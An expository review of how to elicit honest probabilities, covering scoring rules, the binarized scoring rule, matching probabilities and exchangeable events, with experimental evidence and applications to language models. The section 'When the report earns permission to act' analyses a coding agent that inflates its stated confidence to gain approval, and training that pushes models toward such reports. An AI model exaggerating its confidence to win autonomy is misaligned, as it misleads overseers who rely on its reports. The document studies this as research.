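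Even a well-designed payment can change behavior by making people think. Rutström and Wilcox (2009, abstract on the blog Overcoming Bias) had pairs of people repeatedly play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Paying players for their stated beliefs with a scoring rule changed how they played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs were strongly lopsided. Asking for their expectations without payment did not change play. Beliefs inferred from past play also predicted later choices better than stated beliefs did. Random payment doesn't prevent this kind of effect, which may come from attention to the opponent's options rather than hedging.

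### Payoffs that change a model's stated probability

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* describes a related test on language models, using ten cases from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, student dropout and machine failures. The researchers wrote the cases out as prose and asked a model for the probability of the event from the evidence alone. In a fresh context, they gave it the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for a probability and an action in one answer.

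Five pairs of costs set how bad the two possible mistakes were, with ratios ranging from ten to one in one direction to ten to one in the other. Each pair appeared in eight framings, such as an insurance premium, a bet, or a choice between a flat fee and a larger one that depends on the event. The evidence stayed the same, so the model's credence should not have changed. Belief distortion is a change in the stated probability when only the payoffs change.

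Some of the change is chance, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. They compared a single draw from the decision prompt with the average of five draws from the evidence-only prompt, and these would differ a little even if the payoffs had no effect. To find out how much, they measured the spread of repeated answers to the same prompt, σ_C for the decision prompt and σ_A for the evidence-only one. Chance alone should then produce an average gap of about

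floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The division by 5 accounts for the averaging, and √(2/π), about 0.8, converts the standard deviation of a bell-shaped error into its average size. The researchers removed this floor by subtracting squares, which gives an excess distortion of √(gap² − floor²). If both spreads were 0.10, for example, the floor would be 0.087, and an observed gap of 0.20 would leave an excess of 0.18. The method is approximate because it assumes bell-shaped errors. When models answered without reasoning, about half of the repeated pairs of answers were identical, which a bell curve would not produce.

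The researchers tested three small models from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, none with more than about twelve billion parameters. The excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24 when the models answered directly, and between 0.10 and 0.27 when they reasoned first or were given a worked example. In a typical case, a model that gave a student a 50% chance of dropping out from the evidence alone might say 30% or 70% once the prompt included the costs of helping her.

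The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples that paired its own evidence-only probability with the action that probability implied. After training on short answers, the excess fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Unfamiliar framings raised it by at most 0.02, but unfamiliar subjects made it two to three times as large. Training on answers with written-out reasoning reduced the distortion in the four smaller models. It did little for Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B, which already kept their probabilities about as steady when prompted to reason. Since the target was the model's own earlier probability, lower distortion shows that the model is more consistent, not that it is more accurate.

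This distortion is not hedging, because payoffs in these prompts depended on the action and the event, not on the reported probability, so a false report offered no insurance. A respondent who is hedging should report too low a probability if they gain from the event and too high a probability if they lose from it. The measure cannot distinguish these two cases because it averages absolute gaps.

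Other explanations fit at least as well. The model may have picked an action and adjusted its probability to justify it. It may also have treated the payoffs as evidence. An insurer who charges 100 for a policy that pays 1,100 presumably thinks a claim is unlikely, and a reader who learns the price might lower her own estimate. To test for hedging, an experimenter would have to describe both a payment for the report and a stake in the event, then compare prompts that promise both payments with prompts that promise one of the two at random. A model that hedged would shift its report in the direction that insures it when promised both payments, but not when promised one at random. The test would work only on a model that responds to being paid for its report, which Yamin and colleagues' models mostly did not.

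### When the report earns permission to act

A coding agent might say that it is 90% confident in a change, and its user might let it proceed only when the number is high. The agent's report then has a use besides being accurate. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyze an agent that receives a proper score for its report and also values approval. With a quadratic score, an agent with credence p that its action will succeed chooses r to maximize

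γq(r) − β(r − p)²,

where q(r) is the probability of approval after a report of r, γ is what approval is worth to the agent, and β is the weight on accuracy. Only the ratio γ/β matters.

In their worked example the ratio is 0.09, and the person in charge wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success. That would be the right threshold if, for example, a success gained her £6, a failure cost her £4 and doing nothing cost nothing. If she approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent will exaggerate to reach that threshold as long as the squared exaggeration is below 0.09, so by up to 0.3. Every agent with a credence above 0.1 therefore gets approval.

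Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the threshold for approval to 0.7. An agent with a credence of 0.35 would lose 0.1225 by claiming 0.7, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports 0.35 and is not approved. An agent with a credence of 0.5 would lose only 0.04, so it claims 0.7. Agents above 0.7 have no need to exaggerate. The person in charge approves exactly the agents she wanted to approve, but she cannot tell those between 0.4 and 0.7 apart, because they all report 0.7.

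An approval rule could instead be linear, with q(r) = r. Every agent would then report 0.045 above its credence, except close to certainty, and anyone who knew the rule could subtract the difference. But such a rule approves some bad actions and rejects some good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule is best for the person in charge, provided that approval isn't so valuable that an agent at the threshold would claim certainty to get it (in the example, a ratio of at most 0.36). Her best rule therefore makes honest reports unprofitable. The proof covers all strictly proper scores that meet some smoothness conditions, so replacing the quadratic score with a logarithmic one doesn't help.

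Random payment doesn't help either. The agent in this model maximises its average reward, so it has no risk to hedge against. Tossing a coin to decide whether the score or the approval counts would halve both terms and leave their ratio at 0.09. In the rain example, a random draw could separate the friend's £1 from the score because the £1 didn't depend on the report, but here the reported number determines both rewards.

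Setting the right bar requires knowing the ratio. If it were 0.16 instead of 0.09, agents would exaggerate by up to 0.4, and a bar of 0.7 would let through everyone with a credence above 0.3. A developer who chooses the training rewards can know the ratio, but someone who only states an approval rule in a prompt cannot know what approval is worth to the model, if anything. She could look for exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes, but Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes she needs grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many outcomes.

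Training can produce exaggeration without the model reasoning about its interests. In a companion paper, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that for a broad class of random reporting policies under the quadratic score, any reward for autonomy makes the standard training algorithm push the policy away from honest reports. They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations using best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws several answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. The results supported all five of their hypotheses and replicated on two further families of open-weight models, though they caution that the largest effect sizes come from an estimator that inflates them. Because best-of-N sampling only selects among answers, the experiment tests which reports a reward favors among those a model already produces.

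## The binarized scoring rule and what people do with it

The binarized scoring rule, or BSR, removes the need to know a respondent's attitude to risk by turning the quadratic score into a chance of winning one fixed prize. Healy traces the idea through a 1961 paper by C. Smith back to Savage. The rule became popular with experimenters after *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gave a simple procedure for it and tested it.

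### From a report to a prize

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow, and the prize is £8. She reports a probability r. The next day the experimenter squares the error of her report, which gives (1 − r)² if it rained and r² if it stayed dry. A computer then draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the squared error is smaller than that number, she wins the £8. Otherwise she gets nothing (or a smaller prize, in Hossain and Okui's general version).

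If she reported 0.3, her squared error is 0.49 after rain and 0.09 after a dry day. The computer's number exceeds 0.49 with probability 0.51 and exceeds 0.09 with probability 0.91, so her chance of the prize is

0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79.

A report of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in any weather, so it wins 75% of the time. For any credence and report, the chance of winning is

W = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

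which is the formula for the average payment under the QSR, now read as a probability. It is highest at r = p.

Risk aversion drops out because the payment can take only two values. If u(8) and u(0) are the utilities of winning and of getting nothing, her expected utility is

W·u(8) + (1 − W)·u(0) = u(0) + W[u(8) − u(0)].

Her report affects only W. The bracket is positive for anyone who would rather have £8 than nothing, whatever the shape of her utility function in between, so she maximizes W by reporting her credence. The respondent with square-root utility who shaded 0.8 to 0.74 under the QSR would report 0.8 here. She does not have to maximize expected utility, as long as she prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one.

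### What the proof still assumes

The prize must be worth the same to her in rain as on a dry day, an assumption that *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) spells out. If winning adds v₁ to her utility when it rains and v₀ when it doesn't, her best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × (v₁/v₀).

This matters when she has another stake in the event. The woman in the last section had square-root utility, a credence of 0.5 in rain and a friend's promise of £1 if it rained. She reported 0.41 under a £1 QSR. If the experimenter offers her a £1 prize under the BSR instead, winning it adds about 0.41 to her utility if it rains, when she goes from £1 to £2, and 1 if it stays dry, when she goes from nothing to £1. Her best report is therefore 0.29, which is further from her credence than before. The BSR removes the ordinary shading towards one half, but experimenters still have to guard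 against hedging, for instance by paying for one task at random.

The proof also assumes that she combines two kinds of uncertainty. To arrive at 79%, she has to weight the 51% and the 91% by her own degrees of belief about rain, treating those beliefs like the computer's odds. Healy calls this subjective-objective reduction. He shows that if a respondent doesn't reason this way, some rescaled version of the BSR will reward her for a false report. He notes that the assumption has mostly failed in experiments, except in those with scoring rules.

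In early tests, people's reports were closer to the truth under the BSR than under the QSR. Hossain and Okui asked participants about events with known probabilities, and each participant used both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each participant only one rule and got the same result.

The BSR does not reduce the flat-payoff problem. A subject with a credence of 0.3 who reports 0.4 wins 78% of the time instead of 79%. It would take about 13,500 plays with each report for that gap to reach twice its standard error, so nobody will learn from experience that honest reports win more often.

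No other rule that pays in chances of one prize can fix this at every credence. Let G(p) be an honest respondent's chance of winning at credence p, which is 1 − p(1 − p) under the BSR. The more sharply G curves at p, the more a small error there lowers the chance of winning. The slope of G equals the chance of winning if the event happens minus the chance if it doesn't, so it lies between −1 and 1 and can rise by at most 2 over the whole range. Under the BSR, it rises by the full 2 at a constant rate. As Healy shows, any rule that penalizes errors more heavily than the BSR near one credence must penalize them more lightly near another.

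### What people report when they see the payoffs

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, proposed two weak, testable conditions for behavioral incentive compatibility. Telling people the payoffs should make their reports more truthful, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the theoretically best one. They found that the BSR met neither condition.

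To know what an honest report would be, they told participants the probability. In each of ten rounds, a student in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that a random draw had selected the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. She marked her estimate on a slider, then gave two more estimates after seeing balls from the selected urn. The prize was $8. All 299 students read that they could "secure the largest chance of winning the prize by reporting your most-accurate guess". They were in five groups of about 60, which differed in what else they learned:

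- The Information group saw the two chances of winning, one for each urn, for every position of the slider, and learned after each round what chance they had earned.
- The Calculator group saw the same and also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one.
- The No-information group knew only the size of the prize and could ask for the exact payment rule at the end. One student did.
- The Feedback group began with the same instructions as the No-information group but learned after each round what chance they had earned.
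- The Description group read once, in the instructions, how random draws would decide the prize, and saw no figures.

A false report is any first estimate that differs from the stated chance. The last three columns of the table give shares of the reports made when that chance was not 50%.

| Group | False, all chances | False, chance not 50% | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
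| Information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No information | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

When the chance was not 50%, the Information group gave more than twice as many false reports as the No-information group. False reports in the Information group were off by almost 17 points on average, too much to be slips of the slider. Only 15% of that group reported the stated chance correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half of the No-information group.

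The payoff figures make a report near 50% look attractive. When the stated chance of the red urn is 80%, lowering the report from 80% to 70% cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. One student explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the $8 anyway. The students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who shaded their reports this way, although risk aversion causes similar shading under the QSR. Failing to combine the chance of each urn with the chance of winning explains part of the shading, since the calculator helped. Danz and colleagues attribute about 38% of the Information group's false reports to the task itself, 25% to failing to combine the chances and 37% to something else about the payoffs.

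The evidence that false reports lean toward 50% is weaker than the evidence that the figures increase such reports. Within the Information group, movement toward 50% was more common than movement toward the nearer extreme (28.3% against 17.2%), but the difference has a p-value of 0.058. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because withholding the figures cut movement toward 50% from 28.3% to 5.8% but did not significantly change movement toward the nearer extreme.

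The Feedback group doesn't fit this pattern well. Its false reports became more common over the session, as expected if information about payoffs causes them, but in the last two rounds three times as many moved toward the nearer extreme as toward 50%. One possible reason is that these students saw only their chance of winning for the urn that came up. That was usually the likelier urn, and a more extreme estimate would have given them a higher chance.

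The 2020 working paper (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, *Belief Elicitation*) has the same five groups and rates of false reports as the published article, but gives a p-value of 0.051 instead of 0.058. The published article adds the test of direct choices and a study of gender and competition.

The distortion can change a research finding. In that study, Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people add numbers, compete in groups of four and say how likely they are to have come first. Among participants who had not seen the BSR's payoff figures, men rated their chance of winning 15 points higher than women with the same performance did, as in the original experiment. Among those who had, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. A researcher with only the second set of data would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

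### Choosing among the payoffs

To rule out the possibility that participants misreport because the belief question confuses them, Danz and colleagues removed the question. They showed 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue. One pair had a 36% chance of $8 on the red ticket and 96% on the blue, and another had 75% on both. Participants picked a pair for each of two decisions, knowing that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20% in one and 30% in the other.

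When red has a 20% chance of counting, the 36/96 pair wins 84% of the time, more often than any other pair, and it is the pair an honest report of 0.2 would earn. But 50.6% of participants picked a pair closer to the even one and 19.8% picked a more lopsided one, so at most 29.6% picked the best pair. When the chance was 30%, 38.3% picked a pair closer to the even one and 18.5% picked a more lopsided one, so at most 43.2% picked the best pair.

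These participants received no guidance about honesty, and choosing a pair close to the honest one lowered their chance of winning only slightly. Someone who chose the 51/91 pair when the event had a 20% chance gave up one percentage point. Still, the test shows that most people don't see the honest option as the best one when they look at the BSR's payoffs. If they report honestly under the BSR, they do so for some reason other than the payoffs.

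The QSR fails the first condition too. An online version had 60 students in each group. When the chance was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among students who saw the QSR payoffs, compared with 25.6% among those who didn't.

### Replications and a dispute

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data and confirmed the pull toward the center. The reanalysis guards against errors in the original analysis, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

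A new experiment at the technical university in Freiberg was meant to answer this question. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to recruit 140 people at a conference and ask them for five predictions about UK National Lottery draws, whose odds anyone can calculate. Participants would also choose directly among BSR payoffs. The trial registry lists the study as completed in October 2025, with a final sample of eight observations and no published result. A sample that small could hardly settle the question.

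The main challenge comes from Healy, whose slides describe experiments with John Kagel. Some people answered questions alone and then in pairs, and others did the reverse. Partners had to submit the same number and could discuss it in a chat window, so people who shade their reports on purpose should say so there. When 12 of 20 balls were red, 96.6% of participants working alone under the BSR gave the right probability, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payoff details. In the chats, ten of the BSR teams tried out numbers on the payoff calculator, but only one or two knowingly departed from what they believed. Healy reports that an online experiment with about 500 American adults also didn't reproduce the Pittsburgh result.

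Healy suspects that the Pittsburgh screen affected the results, because its slider may have produced inexact answers and its payoff figures, which changed with every movement, may have distracted people. Distraction is the more plausible cause, since the Description group, which read about the draws but saw no changing figures, did almost as well as the No-information group. The slider can't explain the main result, because the No-information group used it too. Even counting only errors of more than five points, 40.6% of the Information group's reports were false when the chance was not 50%. Healy's version also differed in its participants, its typed answers and the scaling of its payoffs, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

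Healy also paid people by a linear rule, like the one in the first section that paid £r or £(1 − r), under which the best report is always 0 or 100%. Surprisingly, in preliminary data, only a few more people than usual gave those answers. Of more than 30 participants, only one suggested doing so in the chat, and their partner dismissed the idea. People who answer honestly when lying would pay more aren't responding to the payoffs, so their honesty under the BSR isn't evidence that its incentives work.

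### Telling respondents that honesty pays

Experimenters can copy the treatment of the No-information group by telling respondents that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning and leaving the formula available on request. Danz and colleagues accept that this produced the most accurate reports, but they are uneasy about it because a payment rule that works only when respondents don't look at it isn't providing the incentive economists intend. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular elicitation methods discourage honest reports.

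The recipe depends on trust. Pęski and Stewart point out that an experimenter can honestly give such an assurance only if it is true, and for some questions no payment makes it true. Under the BSR, the assurance is true for anyone who wants to win and combines probabilities correctly, but not for the woman with the friend's promise.

In Healy's data, people who saw no payoff details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones, perhaps because the details help people concentrate. He would explain the payment in the instructions and keep it off the screens where people answer, which is close to what the Description group saw. That group's instructions also explained the payment without squared errors. The computer draws two random numbers, and the respondent wins if the event happens and her report is above the smaller one, or if it doesn't happen and her report is below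 the larger one. A report r exceeds the smaller number with probability 1 − (1 − r)² and falls below the larger with probability 1 − r², so the chances of winning are the same as under the BSR.

Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less information. If a theory predicts that a player will change her move if she thinks her opponent is more than 30% likely to cooperate, the experimenter can ask whether her credence is above 30% and pay for that answer, with a larger loss for getting it wrong. Others doubt that paying is worthwhile. The blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes a study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which the BSR produced larger errors than a plain unpaid question.

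### A language model as the respondent

With the BSR, unlike the QSR, an experimenter doesn't need to measure a language model's unstable risk aversion, because attitude to risk shouldn't matter when there is only one prize. The argument still requires that the model prefers a larger described chance of a prize it will never receive. That is a lot to assume when most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested barely responded to a described penalty.

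Withholding the formula also works differently with a language model. Students in the No-information group at Pittsburgh didn't know how their reports determined their chance of winning. A model trained on much of the published literature has probably learned about the BSR, its formula and the advice to withhold it. Leaving the formula out of the prompt makes it less prominent but doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and the familiar sentence about the most accurate guess may be enough to make the model draw on it. An experimenter can still compare prompts with and without the payoff figures. That comparison measures the effect of mentioning the payoffs, which is useful to know because developers decide what their prompts mention.

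The lottery tickets make a better test than the known-chance question, which a model could answer by copying the number, as with the urn questions for the QSR. The prompt gives a 20% chance and eleven pairs, none of them labeled 20%, so the model has to work out which is best or choose in some other way. Shuffling the pairs between runs would show whether it chooses by payoff or by position in the list. Many models can do the arithmetic, but they may not act on the result.

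The flat payoff gives a model no more reason to be precise than it gives a person. If a model's reports under the BSR are precise, that is probably because of its training or an instruction to be accurate.

Developers training a model to report honest probabilities are better off using the quadratic score directly as the reward, without the lottery. A training algorithm that maximizes average reward has no risk aversion to neutralize, so giving a reward of 1 with probability equal to the score, and 0 otherwise, favors the same report as the score itself. The random draw only adds noise, so the algorithm needs more examples to learn the same thing. For an honest report of 0.3, the draw makes the variance of the reward about five times as high (0.166 instead of 0.034).

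## Matching probabilities and exchangeable events

Under the binarized scoring rule, a respondent has to average her chances of winning if it rains and if it stays dry, weighted by her credence in each. With two older methods, she only has to say which of two ways to win a prize she prefers. In one, she chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and in the other, between two bets on uncertain events.

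### Matching a bet to a lottery

A person's matching probability for rain is the m at which she is indifferent between a known chance m of winning a prize and winning the same prize if it rains. Healy defines credence by this comparison, but matching probability and credence can differ. A woman might think rain is 70% likely and still prefer a 68% lottery to a bet on rain because she likes to know the odds. Suppose for now that she has no such preference, so that m equals her credence p.

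To find the matching probability m, the experimenter asks for a report r, and a computer then draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is greater than r, the respondent gets a lottery that wins the prize with chance z. Otherwise she gets a bet that wins the prize if it rains. This is a form of the 1964 Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person names the lowest price she would take for an object and sells it if a random offer is at least that high. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) cites a 1973 paper by DuCharme and Donnell as one source of the version for probabilities. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) credits Karni with a 2009 mechanism that rewards honest reports without assuming that the respondent is risk neutral.

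Suppose her credence is 0.7 and she reports 0.8. The exaggeration matters only if z falls between 0.7 and 0.8. If z is 0.76, she gets a bet that she thinks has a 70% chance of winning instead of a lottery with a 76% chance. If she reports 0.6, the error matters only if z falls between 0.6 and 0.7. If z is 0.64, she gets a 64% lottery instead of the 70% bet. A false report therefore either changes nothing or gives her the worse option.

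This also gives the cost of an error. An error of size d matters with probability d and then lowers her chance of winning by d/2 on average, so it costs d²/2. The full formula agrees. She gets the bet with probability r and the lottery with probability 1 − r, and the lottery's chance averages (1 + r)/2, so she wins with probability

rp + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = ½(1 + p²) − (r − p)²/2.

With a credence of 0.7, an honest report wins 74.5% of the time and a report of 0.8 wins 74% of the time. The same misreport lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point under the BSR, so the flat-payoff problem is worse with matching probabilities, where the penalty is half as large.

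Honesty is best however the computer draws z, so an experimenter can concentrate the incentive where she needs it. If she draws z only between 0.5 and 0.9, the same mistake lowers the expected payoff by 1.25 points. But someone with a credence of 0.3 then has no reason to report 0.3 rather than 0.4, since z never falls between those values.

The matching mechanism has weak incentives, but it also requires weaker assumptions about the respondent. Healy shows that she only has to avoid picking an option that is worse whatever number comes up. She doesn't have to multiply her credence by anything. The prize must still be worth the same to her whether or not it rains. A £1 bet on rain pays the woman with the friend's promise only when she already has the friend's money, so her matching probability is 0.29, the same as her report under the BSR.

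Matching probabilities can be confused with "probability matching," psychologists' term for the unrelated habit of choosing each option as often as it pays off. For example, a person who knows that a light turns red 70% of the time and green otherwise might guess red on 70% of trials. She would be right 58% of the time, whereas she would be right 70% of the time if she always guessed red.

### How well people follow the mechanism

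The argument that honest reporting is the best strategy is short, but the procedure is hard to understand. Burdea and Woon recruited 470 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, and assigned them to the matching mechanism, the BSR or a flat fee. They told the matching group that the computer would draw a whole number W from 0 to 100. Participants who reported at least W would earn 40 cents if a statement was true, and those who reported less would get a W% chance of earning 40 cents.

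The matching group answered 47% of the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 73% in the BSR group. The questions had to differ between the groups, so harder questions may explain some of the gap. But participants also rated the matching instructions harder (3.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.0 for the BSR). The instructions said that accurate reports would maximize the chance of a bonus but didn't explain why, so the study doesn't show whether people would find the argument about swapped options easier than the rules.

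Poorer understanding did not lead to clearly worse answers. On questions with a correct answer, such as the chance of a given die roll, 53.6% of reports were exactly right under the matching mechanism and 61.6% under the BSR. The average errors were 12.8 and 11.3 percentage points. Neither difference between the mechanisms was statistically significant. Numeracy had a far larger effect, with low scorers about 43 percentage points less likely to give the exact answer.

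Some people may find it easier to choose between options than to name a number. Hao and Houser (2011) compared two versions of Karni's mechanism. In the "declarative" version, the respondent states r. In the "clock" version, the lottery's chance of winning rises, and the respondent indicates when she would rather have the lottery than the bet. The clock version measured beliefs more accurately when enough participants were naive about the incentives. An experimenter can also present all the comparisons in a table, called a multiple price list, which the next section covers.

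### Splitting the possibilities in half

Savage's question about the two eggs used no lottery. The exchangeability method extends it by adjusting two events until the respondent no longer cares which one the prize depends on. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls such events exchangeable and assumes that she considers them equally likely. If exactly one of them must happen, her probability for each is one half.

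Suppose an experimenter wants to learn a woman's beliefs about tomorrow's noon temperature. He offers her a choice between £10 if the temperature is below some threshold and £10 if it is at or above the threshold, and he moves the threshold until she is indifferent. This happens at 12°C, so she gives each side a probability of 0.5.

He then divides the lower half and offers her a choice between £10 if the temperature is below 9°C and £10 if it is from 9 to 12°C. She is indifferent, so each range gets a probability of 0.25.

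Next he divides the upper half and finds that she is indifferent between a bet on 12 to 14°C and a bet on 14 or more. The four ranges each have a probability of 0.25. He can keep dividing ranges as long as she can tell the bets apart. If she splits the range from 12 to 14 at 13°C, her credence in a temperature of at least 13°C is 0.375.

None of these choices involves a lottery with known odds, and her attitudes to money and uncertainty drop out. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, show this for a respondent who values a bet paying x if E occurs, and y otherwise, at

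f(P(E))·u(x) + [1 − f(P(E))]·u(y).

Here P(E) is her credence in E, u is her utility for money, and f is an increasing function that may shrink or stretch her credence when she acts on it, for example because she distrusts bets with unknown odds. If she is indifferent between bets on A and B with the same payments, then f(P(A)) = f(P(B)). Since f is increasing, P(A) = P(B), and the experimenter does not need to know u or f.

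In December 2012, 82 students in Rotterdam answered such questions about the temperature there and in New York on 15 January, with bets worth €50. On average, they put the midpoint at 2.6°C for Rotterdam and 0.2°C for New York. With a €10 prize, the averages were 2.6°C and −0.2°C, so the stakes made little difference, as the formula predicts. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the beliefs were well calibrated and that errors were substantially smaller than in questions that compared an uncertain bet with a sure amount.

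They did not use the sequence of questions in the example above, where the second question depends on the first answer. In such a chain, a mistake about the midpoint carries over into every later range. A respondent who sees how the chain works may also answer strategically. Suppose the experimenter will next divide only the lower half, and the respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that the temperature will be below 16°C. If she claims that 16°C is her midpoint, she accepts some worse bets at first, but each half of the lower range then has, by her own estimate, a 45% chance of containing the temperature instead of 25%.

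To prevent this, Abdellaoui and colleagues fixed the second and third questions in advance. They asked each student to divide the temperatures below 0°C into two equally likely ranges and, separately, to do the same for those above 0°C. The temperatures between the two dividing points therefore have a total probability of exactly one half. For Rotterdam, the dividing points averaged −3.7°C and 4.9°C.

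The method suits quantities that can be divided at any point, such as temperature. An event such as rain cannot be divided this way, but an experimenter can compare it with a temperature range. If the woman is indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if the temperature is below 9°C, her credence in rain is 0.25, provided that she is equally comfortable betting on either. Baillon found no sign in his experiment that preferring to bet on one source of uncertainty over another affected the method. But he found that the resulting probabilities may not add up, so it is worth checking whether she is also indifferent between bets on 9 to 12°C and 12 to 14°C, which she has not compared directly.

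### A preference for known odds

The main objection to the matching probability goes back to Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described choices between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people don't care which color they bet on in the unknown urn, so they must think red and black equally likely. Yet they would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color wins. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) refers to a large experimental literature that documents this behavior.

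Someone who dislikes unknown odds might find a bet on drawing red from an urn with an unknown mix of colors as good as a lottery with a 45% chance of winning. The matching mechanism then gives her an incentive to report 0.45. This report truthfully states her matching probability, but her credence is 0.5. The same gap can arise when she bets on rain, where the experimenter can't use the symmetry between colors to infer what her credence should be.

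Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, get round this by asking about the event and its opposite. Whatever a person's credence in rain is, her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. If her two matching probabilities add up to less than 1, the shortfall

b = 1 − m(rain) − m(no rain)

measures her dislike of unknown odds. With matching probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, b is 0.1. If she marks down both bets equally, adding half of the shortfall to each gives credences of 0.65 and 0.35.

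People may also fail to mark down both bets equally. Many treat unlikely events as if they were more likely, and likely ones as if they were less so, pulling both towards fifty-fifty. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* found this tendency well beyond the laboratory. Baillon and colleagues allow for it with a straight line,

m = τ + σp,

where τ is a constant and σ is less than 1 for a person whose matching probabilities vary too little with her credence. Subtracting the equation for "no rain" from the one for "rain" removes τ and gives

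p = ½ + [m(rain) − m(no rain)]/(2σ).

If σ is 1, this is the correction above. If σ is 0.85, the woman with matching probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 has a credence of 0.68 in rain instead of 0.65.

To estimate σ, the experimenter needs at least three events, exactly one of which will happen, such as cold, mild and warm weather, and asks for the matching probability of each event and each pair ("cold or mild"). With three events, the credences average 1/3 for single events and 2/3 for pairs, whatever the person believes. The average matching probability should therefore rise by 1/3 from singles to pairs, and σ is the actual rise divided by 1/3. If the singles average 0.36 and the pairs 0.62, σ is 0.78, although b is only 0.02.

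Baillon and colleagues tried this with 104 Rotterdam students and changes in the Amsterdam stock index over about 25 minutes, for a €20 prize. Without time pressure, the students did not dislike the unknown odds and, if anything, slightly preferred them, with an average b of about −0.07. Their average σ was about 0.85, and it fell to about 0.66 when they had 25 seconds for each question. With these averages, a person with a credence of 0.2 would have a matching probability of about 0.28, or 0.34 under time pressure. For ordinary events, then, the pull towards one half may distort reports more than a dislike of unknown odds does. Baillon and colleagues suggest that using natural events also removes the suspicion that someone has rigged the experiment's urns.

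Correcting each matching probability using only its complement can make the credences less coherent when the pull toward one half is strong. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) imagine a player who considers six possible moves by her partner in a game. Her matching probability is 0.5 for the lowest move, 0.2 for each of the next four and 0.3 for the highest, so the six add up to 1.6. For the opposite events, the values are 0.45, 0.7 for each of the middle four, and 0.65. The values for each move and its opposite add up to 0.9 or 0.95, which looks like a mild dislike of unknown odds. If the experimenter sets σ to 1, which assumes no pull, and splits each shortfall equally between the move and its opposite, the six corrected credences add up to 1.85, even further from 1. They add up to 1 if σ is 0.575, which gives credences of about 0.54 for the lowest move, 0.07 for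 each of the next four and 0.20 for the highest.

Paying for one randomly chosen decision can also hide the dislike of ambiguity that b is meant to measure. *Randomize at your own Risk* gives the example of a person who bets on an ambiguous event in one decision and against it in another. Exactly one of her bets will win, so she has a known 50% chance of the prize, like the Copenhagen students who made sure that exactly one of their two tasks would pay. Her two matching probabilities may therefore add up to 1 even though she dislikes ambiguity. People who treat each question separately would still reveal their dislike.

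### Eliciting a matching probability from a language model

An experimenter can put the comparisons to a model one at a time instead of describing the draw of z and asking for r. Each prompt gives the evidence about the weather and offers a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn with k red balls out of 100 is red. She varies k from 5 to 95 in steps of 5 and asks each question 20 times, each in a fresh context, with the urn listed first in half of the runs. Suppose the model chooses the urn in 10% of runs when k is 55, in 40% when it is 60 and in 80% when it is 65. It would choose the urn half the time at about 61, so its matching probability for rain is about 0.61. She then repeats the procedure, replacing the rain bet with £10 if it stays dry.

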